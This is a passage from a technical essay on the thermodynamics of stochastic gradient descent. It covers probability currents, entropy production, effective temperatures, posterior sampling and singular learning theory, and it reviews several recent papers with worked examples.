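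Because $R$ is antisymmetric, it produces rotation, and here probability flows clockwise along the ellipses of equal density. Correlated noise pushes both weights out together along the diagonal, but the second weight has the larger curvature and returns sooner, so the weights come back by a different path. With curvatures $a_1$ and $a_2$ and off-diagonal noise $d$, the off-diagonal entries of $R$ have size $|d\,(a_1-a_2)/(a_1+a_2)|$, so probability circulates only if the noise is correlated and the curvatures differ.

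Entropy production measures how irreversible a process is. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a stretch of path and the probability of the same stretch in reverse, and it is zero in equilibrium. For a Gaussian steady state, its rate is $-\mathrm{tr}(R D^{-1} R\,\Sigma^{-1})$. In the example, $R D^{-1} R = -D/27$ and $\mathrm{tr}(D\Sigma^{-1}) = 3$, so the rate is $1/9$ per unit of time.

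That is a weak arrow of time. The shallow weight loses most of its correlation with its earlier position in one unit of time, and over that interval the average log-ratio is only 1/9, a factor of about 1.12. The flow takes $2\pi\sqrt{14} \approx 23.5$ units to complete a lap. The weights' correlation with their starting position decays long before then, so no single run would visibly circulate.

Chaudhari and Soatto argued that the most likely paths of SGD resemble closed loops. Their argument assumes that the velocity of the flow has zero divergence, so that the flow follows contours of equal probability. The assumption holds in the two-weight example, but the loops there are streamlines of the average flow rather than paths that the weights follow. They also reported Fourier spectra of the weights from a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Reversing the recording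 of a weight in time doesn't change its power spectrum, so these spectra are at best indirect evidence of a current.

Momentum makes weights oscillate. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin and colleagues (2021) analyse linear regression with momentum and find a steady state with a modified loss and a current in the joint space of weights and velocities. They describe this as the broken detailed balance that Chaudhari and Soatto predicted. But such a current can also exist in equilibrium. A pendulum in thermal equilibrium with the surrounding air circulates through position and velocity, and this is consistent with equilibrium because reversing time also reverses the velocity. Only the part of the current that this reversal can't explain is a departure from equilibrium.

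A current can also make a sampler converge faster. Ohzeki studies forces added for this purpose, which break detailed balance but leave the stationary distribution unchanged. SGD's own current speeds up convergence slightly. In the two-weight example, removing the current while keeping the same noise and the same $\Sigma$ would lower the slowest relaxation rate from 1 to 0.93.

### Measuring the circulation

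Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, tested this theory on two models. The first was a network with seven weights and one hidden layer of two units. They fitted it to 200 points on a bell-shaped curve with added noise, using batches of 10 and a penalty on large weights, which gave the loss a single minimum. The second was a linear classifier with 490 weights, which they trained by squared error, in batches of 100, on 60,000 MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

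They ran each model for between ten million and a hundred million steps and compared the fluctuations with the covariance equation. All 28 distinct covariances in the small network and all 120,295 in the classifier agreed well with the prediction. To measure the current, they added up the area that each pair of weights swept out around the minimum, counting one direction of rotation as positive and the other as negative. The average area per step equals the corresponding entry of the circulation matrix, which is $R$ in the example above. In equilibrium this average is zero. The measured entries matched the theory and were not zero.

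They also checked two fluctuation theorems, which constrain how the entropy production $\sigma$ varies between stretches of path. The detailed theorem gives the odds of seeing a stretch that destroys entropy rather than producing it:

$$\frac{P(-\sigma)}{P(\sigma)} = e^{-\sigma}.$$

Averaging over all stretches then gives the integral theorem, $\langle e^{-\sigma}\rangle = 1$, so the mean of $\sigma$ can't be negative. For stretches of one to three steps, the measured average was within 0.02% of 1 in the regression network and within 2% in the classifier. They report a test of the detailed theorem only for the regression network, where it held within error bars.

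An equilibrium process satisfies both theorems trivially, since its $\sigma$ is always zero. The agreement therefore mainly supports the theory's approximations of Gaussian noise and small steps. The evidence against equilibrium is that the mean of $\sigma$ was positive and grew with the length of the stretch at the predicted rate.

These models are much simpler than deep networks. The classifier's loss is exactly quadratic, and both models have far fewer weights than examples. Entropy production involves $D^{-1}$, so $D$ must have an inverse. When weights outnumber examples, it has none, even if every weight affects the loss. Ignoring the weights that never affect the loss, which Adhikari and colleagues argue can ensure an inverse, is therefore not enough in that case.

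### Uneven noise without a current

Adhikari and colleagues expect SGD to be out of equilibrium because it violates the Einstein relation, which requires the noise matrix to be proportional to the matrix that converts slope into motion. SGD responds equally to slopes in every direction, but its noise is stronger in some directions than in others. This violation rules out a Gibbs distribution in the training loss, at least when the noise is constant and the loss is bowl-shaped. However, a second model in their paper shows that violating the relation does not guarantee a probability current.

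In the "earthquake" model, each step uses the full gradient, evaluated at weights displaced by Gaussian noise of size $\zeta$. Near a minimum with Hessian $A$, the displacement $\zeta z$ adds noise $\eta\zeta Az$ to the step. The noise covariance is proportional to $A^2$, which has the same principal axes as $A$, so the current is zero. The variance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is $\eta\zeta^2\lambda/2$, so the weights spread most along the directions of highest curvature.

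Feng and Tu found this reversed pattern in SGD in 2021, and Adhikari and colleagues also saw it in their regression network, along with currents. The earthquake model reproduced the pattern in equilibrium, on an effective landscape whose Hessian is the inverse of the real landscape's, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that there are currents.

### Irreversible steps

The rate of 1/9 in the two-weight example assumes Gaussian noise. A real dataset has a finite number of batches, so one SGD step can land on only finitely many points, and the reverse step usually has probability zero. The entropy production is therefore infinite, as Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*. They get a finite value by adding fictitious noise, rescaling the entropy production, and letting the noise go to zero.

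To leading order in the learning rate $\eta$, this measure of irreversibility and three others all depend on the same quantity, $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient used in the update. The first of the other three is the error from treating discrete steps as continuous motion. The second comes from repeatedly halving the step size and tracking how the update rule has to change. The third comes from taking a step forward and then a step with the sign of the learning rate reversed. For a single weight $\theta$ and a quadratic loss of curvature $\lambda$ centred at zero, this round trip misses the starting point by $\eta^2\lambda^2\theta$. Training behaves as though $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|g\|^2$ were added to the loss, which pushes the weights towards regions where gradients are small.

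To test this push, Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens corrupted. After up to a thousand iterations, they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it led to larger ones. Their explanation is that the linear model has only one minimum, while the transformer can move to weights where the gradients fluctuate less. They used Adam, so the result doesn't transfer directly to plain SGD.

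This kind of irreversibility is different from circulation. Full-batch gradient descent on one weight is irreversible in this sense at every step before it reaches the minimum, although no current can circulate along a line. The four measures therefore show that finite training steps have a direction in time, but not whether the steady state is an equilibrium.

### Shuffled batches and corrected samplers

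The Fokker-Planck equation applies only when batches are independent, but shuffling the data makes the batches within a pass depend on each other. Adhikari and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the weights only at the end of each pass. Successive passes use independent shuffles, so the equation applies again, with a different loss and a different noise matrix.

A pass takes $n = N/B$ steps. With independent batches, the noise matrix for a whole pass is $n$ times the matrix for one step. Shuffling multiplies the whole-pass noise along a principal direction of curvature $\lambda$ by about $(\eta n\lambda)^2/12$ when $n$ is large. The noise within a pass would cancel completely if the slope didn't change slightly as the weights move. For the shallow direction in the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 100, $\eta n\lambda = 0.1$, so shuffling would reduce the variance by a factor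 of about 1,200.

The measured effect was even larger. In both models, shuffling reduced the covariances by about four orders of magnitude, making fluctuations about a hundred times smaller. It also moved the centre of the distribution away from the minimum of the loss, because the effective loss for shuffled training includes a term of order $\eta$ that penalises large gradients on individual examples. On average, the shuffled runs still ended closer to the true minimum, since the drop in noise outweighed the shift. The steady state still had currents, but their size changed. A routine choice about data loading can therefore change the width of SGD's distribution far more than the circulation does.

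Smaller mini-batch noise is useful for sampling a posterior, where the noise should come from a source one controls. In SGLD, mini-batch noise contaminates the noise added by hand. Adhikari and colleagues propose a variant, SGWORLD, which works in three stages:

1. Run one pass of SGD over shuffled data.
2. Add Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta n$ to every weight, for a loss scaled so that the posterior is $e^{-L}$.
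3. Add a correction that cancels the shift in the effective loss.

The added noise has variance proportional to $\eta$. Mini-batch noise adds variance proportional to $\eta^2$ in SGLD but only $\eta^4$ in SGWORLD, so the relative errors in the covariance are of order $\eta$ and $\eta^3$. For small errors, the KL divergence from the posterior grows as the square of the relative error, so it is proportional to $\eta^2$ for SGLD and $\eta^6$ for SGWORLD. Cutting the learning rate tenfold would therefore reduce the divergence by a factor of a hundred for SGLD and a million for SGWORLD.

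Adhikari and colleagues calculated these rates for a linear regression with three weights and a known posterior. Without the third stage, SGWORLD was only marginally better than SGLD. That stage requires the gradient of the shift in the loss, and they have left to future work how to estimate this gradient efficiently in large networks.

Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*. They give each weight a velocity, a friction and a fictitious mass, and set a target for the total noise at the chosen temperature. Mini-batches supply part of that noise, so the algorithm estimates their contribution to each weight and adds only the rest. They have run the method on networks with more than a million weights.

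This accounts for the variance of each weight's noise but not for correlations between weights, which drove the circulation in the two-weight example. Estimating every correlation would take too much computation, so Zambon and colleagues make them negligible by increasing the weights' masses. A heavier weight needs more thermal noise in its momentum to stay at the same temperature, but the mini-batch noise stays the same and so becomes a smaller share of the total. The algorithm periodically rechecks this share and increases the mass of any weight whose share exceeds a limit.

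For three-layer networks that classified noisy copies of random patterns, the algorithm's equilibrium statistics matched those from hybrid Monte Carlo, a slower method that uses the full dataset and accepts or rejects each proposed move so as to preserve detailed balance. Intermediate temperatures gave the best accuracy on new data, comparable to SGD's. The algorithm samples the posterior only at $T = 1/N$. Its equilibrium also depends on keeping mini-batch noise to a small fraction of the total noise, whereas in plain SGD all the noise comes from mini-batches.

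### Which minimum does SGD favour?

Circulation around one minimum doesn't determine how a very long run divides its time between several minima. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues study this division in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (2024), using large-deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events. They work with the discrete updates directly because the continuous-time approximation takes exponentially longer to reach its stationary distribution as the learning rate shrinks, which gives its errors time to build up.

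The rare event here is a long climb against the gradient. Its probability falls like $e^{-A/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the slope and the noise along the route. Azizian and colleagues combine the climbs with the smallest $A$ between minima, saddles and maxima to assign each of them an energy $E$. In the long run, SGD visits each with a frequency of roughly $e^{-E/\eta}$. This has the form of a Gibbs distribution with the learning rate as its temperature, but the energies depend on the noise as well as the loss. The region with the lowest energy, which SGD visits most often, therefore need not contain the global minimum of the loss.

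A single weight with two minima shows how this can happen. Suppose the barrier between them is 2 units above the left minimum and 1 unit above the right one, so the left minimum is better. Let the noise be $D = 4T$ on the left of the barrier and $D = T$ on the right. By the equilibrium condition, the relative probability of the minima depends on each height divided by the local noise, which is $0.5/T$ on the left and $1/T$ on the right. Apart from constant factors, the process therefore favours the worse minimum by $e^{0.5/T}$, or about 22,000 to 1 at $T = 0.05$. At the same $T$, a Gibbs distribution with uniform noise $T$ would favour the better minimum by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million to 1.

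No current can flow in this example, so the process is in exact equilibrium, yet its error is much worse than that of the circulating pair of weights. Conversely, a Gibbs-like formula doesn't imply detailed balance. The circulating pair has the density $e^{-x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x/2}$, which is a Gibbs distribution for a suitably altered loss. Azizian and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the currents Adhikari and colleagues measured.

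To illustrate the theorem, Azizian and colleagues ran SGD on a two-variable test function with four minima and plotted 1,000 samples from runs of 20,000 steps alongside the predicted distribution. The theorem is harder to apply to neural networks, because it assumes that the points of zero gradient form a finite number of connected pieces and that the noise reaches every direction at every setting of the weights. Mini-batch noise can't reach every direction when weights outnumber examples, and it disappears wherever every example's gradient is zero. The predicted frequencies also describe an unlimited run at a small learning rate, where crossings between minima are exponentially rare.

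## Does SGD training have a temperature?

In the formula of Azizian and colleagues, the learning rate acts as a temperature. In simpler models of SGD, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, acts as the temperature, and many papers call it the temperature of SGD. If the name were accurate, SGD would sample a Gibbs distribution in the training loss, and we would only need to check whether its temperature matched the posterior's, $1/N$. Researchers have found several thermodynamic laws that hold well in trained networks, but most of these laws would hold just as well if different directions in weight space had different temperatures.

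### What η/B controls

If mini-batch noise were uniform, with $C = cI$, SGD with small steps would settle into the Gibbs distribution at temperature

$$T = \frac{\eta c}{2B}.$$

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size would leave $T$ unchanged. Papers that call $T$ a temperature usually drop the constant and write $T \propto \eta/B$, as *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

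A Gibbs distribution constrains every direction separately. Near a minimum, its variance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is $T/\lambda$, so curvature times variance must equal $T$ in all directions. Half of that product is the average loss that fluctuations add in the direction, and physicists call this equal sharing equipartition. For SGD, the variance formula for finite steps gives direction $k$ its own temperature,

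$$T_k = \frac{\eta c_k}{2B}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda_k/2},$$

where $c_k$ is the noise variance and $\lambda_k$ the curvature in that direction. Lowering $\eta/B$ cools every direction, but it doesn't make their temperatures equal. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 100, where the noise followed the curvature, the temperatures are about 0.00005 in the shallow direction and 0.005 in the steep one. The posterior's is 0.001 in both.

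Large steps make the temperatures unequal even if the noise is uniform, because the second factor grows with curvature. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, checked this factor in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Itin recorded 1,000 snapshots of the weights in each run and measured their variance along the three directions of highest curvature. The small-step formula omits the second factor, and the median variance was 1.3 times its prediction in directions far from the stability limit $\eta\lambda = 2$ and 2.4 times in directions near it. The full formula had a median error of 7% or less in directions up to halfway to the limit, but near the limit it predicted twice the measured variance. Each prediction used the noise measured in its own direction, so the results support a separate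 temperature for each direction rather than a common one.

### Loss against entropy

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues define temperature through free energy, without reference to the noise. Let $U$ be the mean training loss of a stationary distribution and $S$ its entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread. The Gibbs distribution at temperature $T$ has the lowest free energy, $F = U - TS$, of any distribution. They hypothesise that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises $F$ at some temperature that rises with the learning rate.

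They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates, for 1.6 million steps per run, with batches of 128. The network with 64 channels was large enough to fit every training example, but the one with 8 channels was not. They fixed the length of the weight vector because changes in its length would have altered the effective learning rate. Nobody can measure entropy accurately in so many dimensions, so they estimated it from the distances between 1,000 weight settings along a run, assuming that the estimate rises and falls with the true entropy.

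Loss $U$ and entropy $S$ both rose with the learning rate, and the authors took the slope $dU/dS$ as the temperature $T$. This choice automatically gives the free energy a flat point at each observed learning rate. The hypothesis could still have failed, because the flat point is a minimum only if $U$ curves upwards as a function of $S$. It did for the 8-channel network, after smoothing and the exclusion of learning rates that were too low for training to settle or so high that the weights wandered almost at random. The authors give confidence intervals for $T$, but they have no independent prediction of $T$ against which to calculate an error.

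A distribution of the wrong shape can pass this test. In the two-weight example, SGD has variance $s = \eta/(2B)$ in both directions, so $U = 50.5\,s$ and $S = \ln s$ plus a constant. The slope is

$$\frac{dU}{dS} = 50.5\,s = 50.5\,\frac{\eta}{2B},$$

which rises with the learning rate exactly as the hypothesis requires. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $B = 10$ it is about 0.0025, the average of the two directional temperatures. The Gibbs distribution at 0.0025 has the same mean loss but covers about five times the area, so its free energy is lower than SGD's. The experiment can't detect this because it compares each SGD distribution only with those that SGD reached at other learning rates.

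The 64-channel network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates its loss and entropy kept falling, and the slope, now calculated along each run, fell towards zero. The authors attribute this to mini-batch noise vanishing at a minimum that fits every example. Near such a minimum, SGD contracts towards a single point, while the posterior stays spread out because its temperature remains $1/N$.

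### An ideal gas of weights

A second group's paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), adds pressure and volume to the analogy. It relies on normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network so that multiplying the preceding weights by a constant does not change the output. In a fully scale-invariant network this is true of all the trained weights, so the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length $r$. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the vector, and each gradient step makes the vector longer, while weight decay shortens it.

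The length settles where the two effects balance. Suppose that at $r = 1$ the mini-batch noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to the weights. Gradients shrink in proportion to $1/r$, so at length $r$ the noise adds $\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)/r^2$ to the squared length per step. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ removes $2\eta\gamma r^2$. Setting the two equal gives

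$$r^4 = \frac{\eta\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\gamma}.$$

If the noise is uniform, the directions follow a Gibbs distribution with temperature $T = \eta\sigma^2/(2r^2)$. If we call $\gamma$ the pressure $p$ and $r^2/2$ the volume $V$, the balance becomes the ideal-gas law, $pV = \tfrac{d-1}{2}T$. Because $r$ depends on $\eta$, $\gamma$ and $B$, and $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $1/B$ at a given point, this temperature scales as $\sqrt{\eta\gamma/B}$ rather than $\eta/B$.

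The main experiment used a narrow version of the ResNet-18 image classifier with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of learning rate and weight decay, with batches of 128. The noise strength $\sigma^2$ varied, mainly with the product $\eta\gamma$, whereas the ideal gas requires it to be constant. With the measured $\sigma^2$ in the formula, the predicted length agreed well with the measured one except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. Itin trained the same network and found the squared length 4–9% above the value implied by the measured noise when $\eta\gamma$ was at most 0.0001, and 19–45% above it when $\eta\gamma$ was between 0.002 and 0.005. Much of the excess arises because the full gradient also lengthens the vector, an effect the continuous-time formula ignores.

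This agreement says little about a Gibbs distribution, because the balance involves only the total noise power. It would hold if nearly all the noise were in a few directions. When the noise is uneven, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues replace the loss by the unknown potential $\Phi$ that Chaudhari and Soatto defined from the stationary distribution. They could not measure this energy, so for real networks they tested only the length and a relation for the entropy:

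$$\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln\eta}\right)_{\gamma} - \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln\gamma}\right)_{\eta} = \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

This is a Maxwell relation. In physics, such relations follow from the existence of a free energy, so confirming one looks like evidence that training minimises a free energy. The authors estimated the entropy from 1,000 weight vectors per run and smoothed the estimates with a quadratic fit. The two sides of the relation then differed by at most about 3%.

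### The same relation from rescaling

Itin derives the relation without a free energy. Take any training run of a scale-invariant network, multiply the weights by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, multiply the learning rate by $\alpha$, and divide the weight decay by $\alpha$. The gradient at the enlarged weights is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the step becomes

$$\alpha\eta\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt{\alpha}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\eta g,$$

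which is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times the old step. The fraction of the weights lost to decay at each step, $\eta\gamma$, stays the same. If both runs use the same batches, the new one is therefore an enlarged copy of the old one at every step.

The two runs have the same distribution over directions, so their entropies differ only because the sphere has grown. Each of its $d-1$ dimensions is longer by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which adds $\tfrac{d-1}{2}\ln\alpha$ to the entropy. The left side of the Maxwell relation measures this change, since the rescaling raises $\ln\eta$ by $\ln\alpha$ and lowers $\ln\gamma$ by the same amount. The derivation holds for noise of any shape, steps of any size, and stationary states with or without circulating currents.

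It also explains why the relation held although $\sigma^2$ varied. The noise strength depends on $\eta\gamma$, which the rescaling doesn't change, and any bias in the entropy estimate that depends only on $\eta\gamma$ cancels too. The 3% error therefore measures how well the entropy was estimated and smoothed, and perhaps how fully the runs had settled, but it isn't evidence for a Gibbs distribution over any other stationary distribution with the same symmetry.

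The symmetry also implies that the relation should fail if some trained weights are not scale-invariant and their learning rate changes along with the rest, because the second run is then no longer an enlarged copy of the first. Itin simulated three scale-invariant groups of weights and one extra weight. With the extra weight frozen, the left side measured 30.00, matching the 30 that the symmetry requires. When the extra weight was trained, the left side rose to 34.96, close to the predicted 35.09. This effect may explain the larger deviations that Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues reported for partly scale-invariant networks.

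Another of Itin's simulations coupled two groups of weights whose noise temperatures differed by a factor of 4.2. Both groups satisfied the exact balance between growth and decay, yet a probability current circulated between them, with a strength within 2% of the prediction. So a stationary state can satisfy such a balance exactly while having two temperatures and a probability current.

The networks also may not have reached a single stationary state. In Itin's SGD runs, different random seeds at the same settings gave squared lengths that differed by 3–10%, although the standard errors were at most 1%. Either the runs were too short, or different starting points led to different stationary states.

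### Equipartition in a language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, apply the analogy to a loss surface shaped like a river valley. In their model, the weights bounce quickly between steep valley walls while drifting slowly along a nearly flat river. They assume that the gradient noise has the same variance $\sigma_g^2$ in every steep direction. SGD then adds an average loss of $\eta\sigma_g^2/4$ in each of these directions, regardless of curvature. They identify this equal added loss with equipartition and the learning rate $\eta$ with temperature. A simplified version of the Adam optimiser, which uses only the sign of each gradient, also gives an added loss proportional to $\eta$ and independent of curvature.

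They tested the proportionality on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on web text for 10,000 steps with Adam. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 and then lowered it over the last 1,000 steps to a range of final values. For the larger final values, the validation loss followed

$$\text{loss} = 3.145 + 110\,\eta_{\text{final}}.$$

They give no error for this fit in the main text. The loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that, which they attribute to cooling too fast for the weights to adjust. From the slope and the measured noise, they estimate that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep.

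A straight-line relationship between loss and learning rate is weak evidence for equipartition. Even if every direction had its own noise strength and temperature, each direction's share of the loss would be proportional to the learning rate when steps are small, and so would the total. Testing equipartition requires measuring directions separately. Ignashin and colleagues found equal variances across directions for SGD in a smaller language model, which contradicts equipartition because steeper directions then add more loss. Their result doesn't carry over directly to Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

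Liu and colleagues also looked for the entropy term. As noise bounces the weights between the valley walls, it adds a push towards wider stretches of the valley to the average slope along the river. A higher learning rate strengthens this push, so it could change how far training descends for a given sum of learning rates. They compared steady rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, with the same final rate, and plotted the loss against the summed learning rate. The three curves nearly coincided, which suggests the push was weak, at least early in training.

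### Can mini-batch noise count as a temperature?

The laws so far leave open whether mini-batch noise could act as a temperature in the strict sense. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, a preprint on how language models acquire abilities, sets three conditions for this:

1. The noise is equally strong in every direction.
2. Its strength doesn't depend on the current weights, and in particular it doesn't vanish at minima.
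3. The resulting stationary distribution is the Gibbs distribution of the loss, so that the standard formula for crossing barriers applies.

In Kramers' formula, the rate of crossing a barrier of height $\Delta L$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta L/T}$. For Langevin dynamics, the third condition follows from the first two.

Dong argues that mini-batch noise does not meet the conditions for a temperature because it is highly uneven across directions and dies away where the gradients of individual examples do. The evidence for the first claim comes from Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements of the noise covariance. To test the second, Dong measured SGD's noise power in small transformers and found that it differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had learned the task and networks still stuck on a plateau. This difference matters because the rate of barrier crossing depends exponentially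 on temperature. If the noise were otherwise uniform, a barrier ten times the higher temperature would be 25 times the lower one, making crossings about 3 million times rarer at the lower temperature. The vanishing temperature in the 64-channel network of Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues is independent evidence for the second claim.

The first condition is stricter than necessary. The preconditioned SGD of Mandt and colleagues has uneven noise, but it still samples the posterior near a minimum because its learning rates are uneven in a matching way. The general condition is the Einstein relation, which requires uniform noise only when every weight has the same learning rate, as in plain SGD.

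The distinction affects Dong's experiments. Dong trained the small transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW effectively gives each weight its own learning rate. Dong adds uniform Gaussian noise to the weights and treats it as a true temperature. But if AdamW moves one weight ten times as far as another for the same slope, uniform noise leaves the faster-moving weight at a tenth of the other's temperature. The added noise therefore meets the first two conditions but doesn't produce the Gibbs distribution that the third requires.

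Dong also tested learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and rescaled combinations of these, and concluded that none acts as a temperature. According to Dong, a higher learning rate speeds up training but doesn't otherwise help it cross barriers. This can't be true in general, because under the assumptions of Azizian and colleagues, a higher learning rate makes crossings far more common, even when the noise is uneven. Small transformers trained with AdamW need not satisfy those assumptions, so both results may be right in their own settings. Dong accepts that one can define other effective temperatures for SGD, including some measured from its response to small pushes, and claims only that none of them justifies the equilibrium formula for escape.

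### From a temperature to the posterior

Even if training has a genuine temperature, that temperature must equal $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, for training to sample the Bayesian posterior. For GPT-2 small, the fit of Liu and colleagues implies an added loss of $110 \times 0.0006 = 0.066$ at the steady learning rate. The model saw about 4.9 billion tokens (pieces of text). If each counts as one example, a posterior at $T = 1/N$ would add a loss of $1/(2N)$ per direction, or about 0.0005 for 5 million steep directions. Training would then be about 130 times too hot. Even if all 124 million directions counted, the posterior would add only 0.013. These rough estimates assume equipartition, but they suggest that the steady phase of training samples, at best, a tempered posterior much broader than the Bayesian one. Lowering the learning rate narrows the gap, but then the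 weights need more steps to settle.

A successful thermodynamic law shows that a few averages, such as the mean loss or the length of the weight vector, depend predictably on the training settings. That helps in choosing a learning rate and is some evidence that those averages have settled. Posterior sampling also requires the right relative probabilities for individual weight vectors, which the averages barely constrain. Because SGD lacks a common temperature, the posterior can't be its stationary distribution over weights. This doesn't rule out the claim about many early-stopped runs, since that claim involves no stationary state.

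## What happens where the loss has flat directions?

The covariance equation for SGD assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum, but in neural networks it usually doesn't. For a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and output $uvx$, if the best product is $uv = 1$, every point on that hyperbola fits equally well, so the loss has a valley instead of a single lowest point. Larger networks have many such valleys. For example, if all the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any values without changing the output.

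A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, and the corresponding direction is flat. The Gaussian approximation to the posterior fails there because it gives each direction a variance inversely proportional to its curvature, so the variance is infinite where the curvature is zero. The posterior's true shape depends on higher-order terms of the loss. Singular learning theory therefore describes a minimum by the volume of low-loss weights around it.

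### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value. For one weight with loss $w^2$, these weights form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, which shrinks much more slowly as $\epsilon$ falls. With $d$ weights and a non-degenerate Hessian $A$, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det A}$. At a degenerate minimum $\det A = 0$, so that formula breaks down, and the general law is

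$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is now the local learning coefficient, not the curvature it stood for in the formulas above. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, which is often 1. A lower $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum. For example, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ for the loss $w^2$, $1/4$ for $w^4$ and $d/2$ for any non-degenerate minimum with $d$ weights.

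Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) stress in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* that counting flat directions is not enough to determine the learning coefficient. The losses $w_1^2$ and $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ both have one flat direction at the origin, but their coefficients are $1/2$ and $3/4$.

The coefficient determines how much posterior probability a region holds. Suppose the lowest loss in the region is $L_0$ and $m = 1$. The volume of weights with excess loss between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon + d\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}d\epsilon$, so with a smooth prior the region's share of the posterior is proportional to

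$$Z \;\propto\; e^{-NL_0}\int_0 \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-N\epsilon}\,d\epsilon \;\propto\; e^{-NL_0}\,N^{-\lambda}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula,

$$-\log Z \approx N L_0 + \lambda \log N.$$

The older Bayesian information criterion has the same form with $d/2$ in place of $\lambda$, because it assumes a non-degenerate minimum.

If two minima have the same loss but one is shaped like $w^2$ and the other like $w^4$, the posterior odds in favour of the flatter one grow as $N^{1/2-1/4} = N^{1/4}$. Up to constants, that is a factor of 10 at $N = 10{,}000$. A difference in loss eventually outweighs flatness as $N$ grows, and at $N = 10{,}000$ an extra mean loss of 0.00023 at the flatter minimum would already cancel the factor of 10. In a large network, where two solutions might differ in $\lambda$ by 10, the odds would grow as $N^{10}$, and it would take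 an extra loss of about 0.009 to cancel them at the same $N$.

All of this is about the posterior. The blog post *my impression of singular learning theory* accepts that SGD might favour broad basins but doubts that the theory will apply to real networks. Its author sees no mechanism that would draw SGD to singular points, where many broad basins meet.

### SGD on four small loss surfaces

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, looked for such a mechanism in models with one or two weights. Each model outputs $Q(w)\,x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial. The inputs are Gaussian and the targets are pure Gaussian noise, so the loss is $Q^2$, apart from constants, and the best models have $Q = 0$. They tried four loss surfaces, and on each one the posterior increasingly favours the most degenerate point as data accumulate.

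| Surface | Loss | λ at the less degenerate minima | λ at the most degenerate point | Behaviour of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and flat wells | $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | Leaves the sharp well |
| Two flat wells | $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$ | 1/4 | 1/6 | Stays in the well where it starts |
| Curved valley | $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | Drifts towards the origin |
| Flat valley | $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$ | 1/4 | 1/4, with $m=2$ | Stays where it meets the valley |

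The coefficients in the table follow from the volume law. Corlouer and Macé also state this law, but they appear to use a convention that doubles the coefficients, giving 1 for $w^2$. The doubling doesn't change the ranking of the wells. In the flat valley, however, the origin has the same $\lambda$ as the rest of the line and only a higher multiplicity, so the posterior odds in its favour grow only as $\log N$.

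For the sharp and flat wells, Corlouer and Macé ran 10,000 copies of SGD from random points between the two minima, with $w_0 = 1.8$, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Within 500 steps almost all the runs had ended up in the flat well, and the share left in the sharp one fell exponentially. This matches the posterior's preference, but probably for an unrelated reason. The curvature at the sharp minimum is at least $16w_0^4 \approx 168$, so curvature times learning rate is at least 1.7, close to the limit of 2 beyond which SGD overshoots by more at every step. (If the squared error has no factor of ½, the product is 3.4, well past the limit.)

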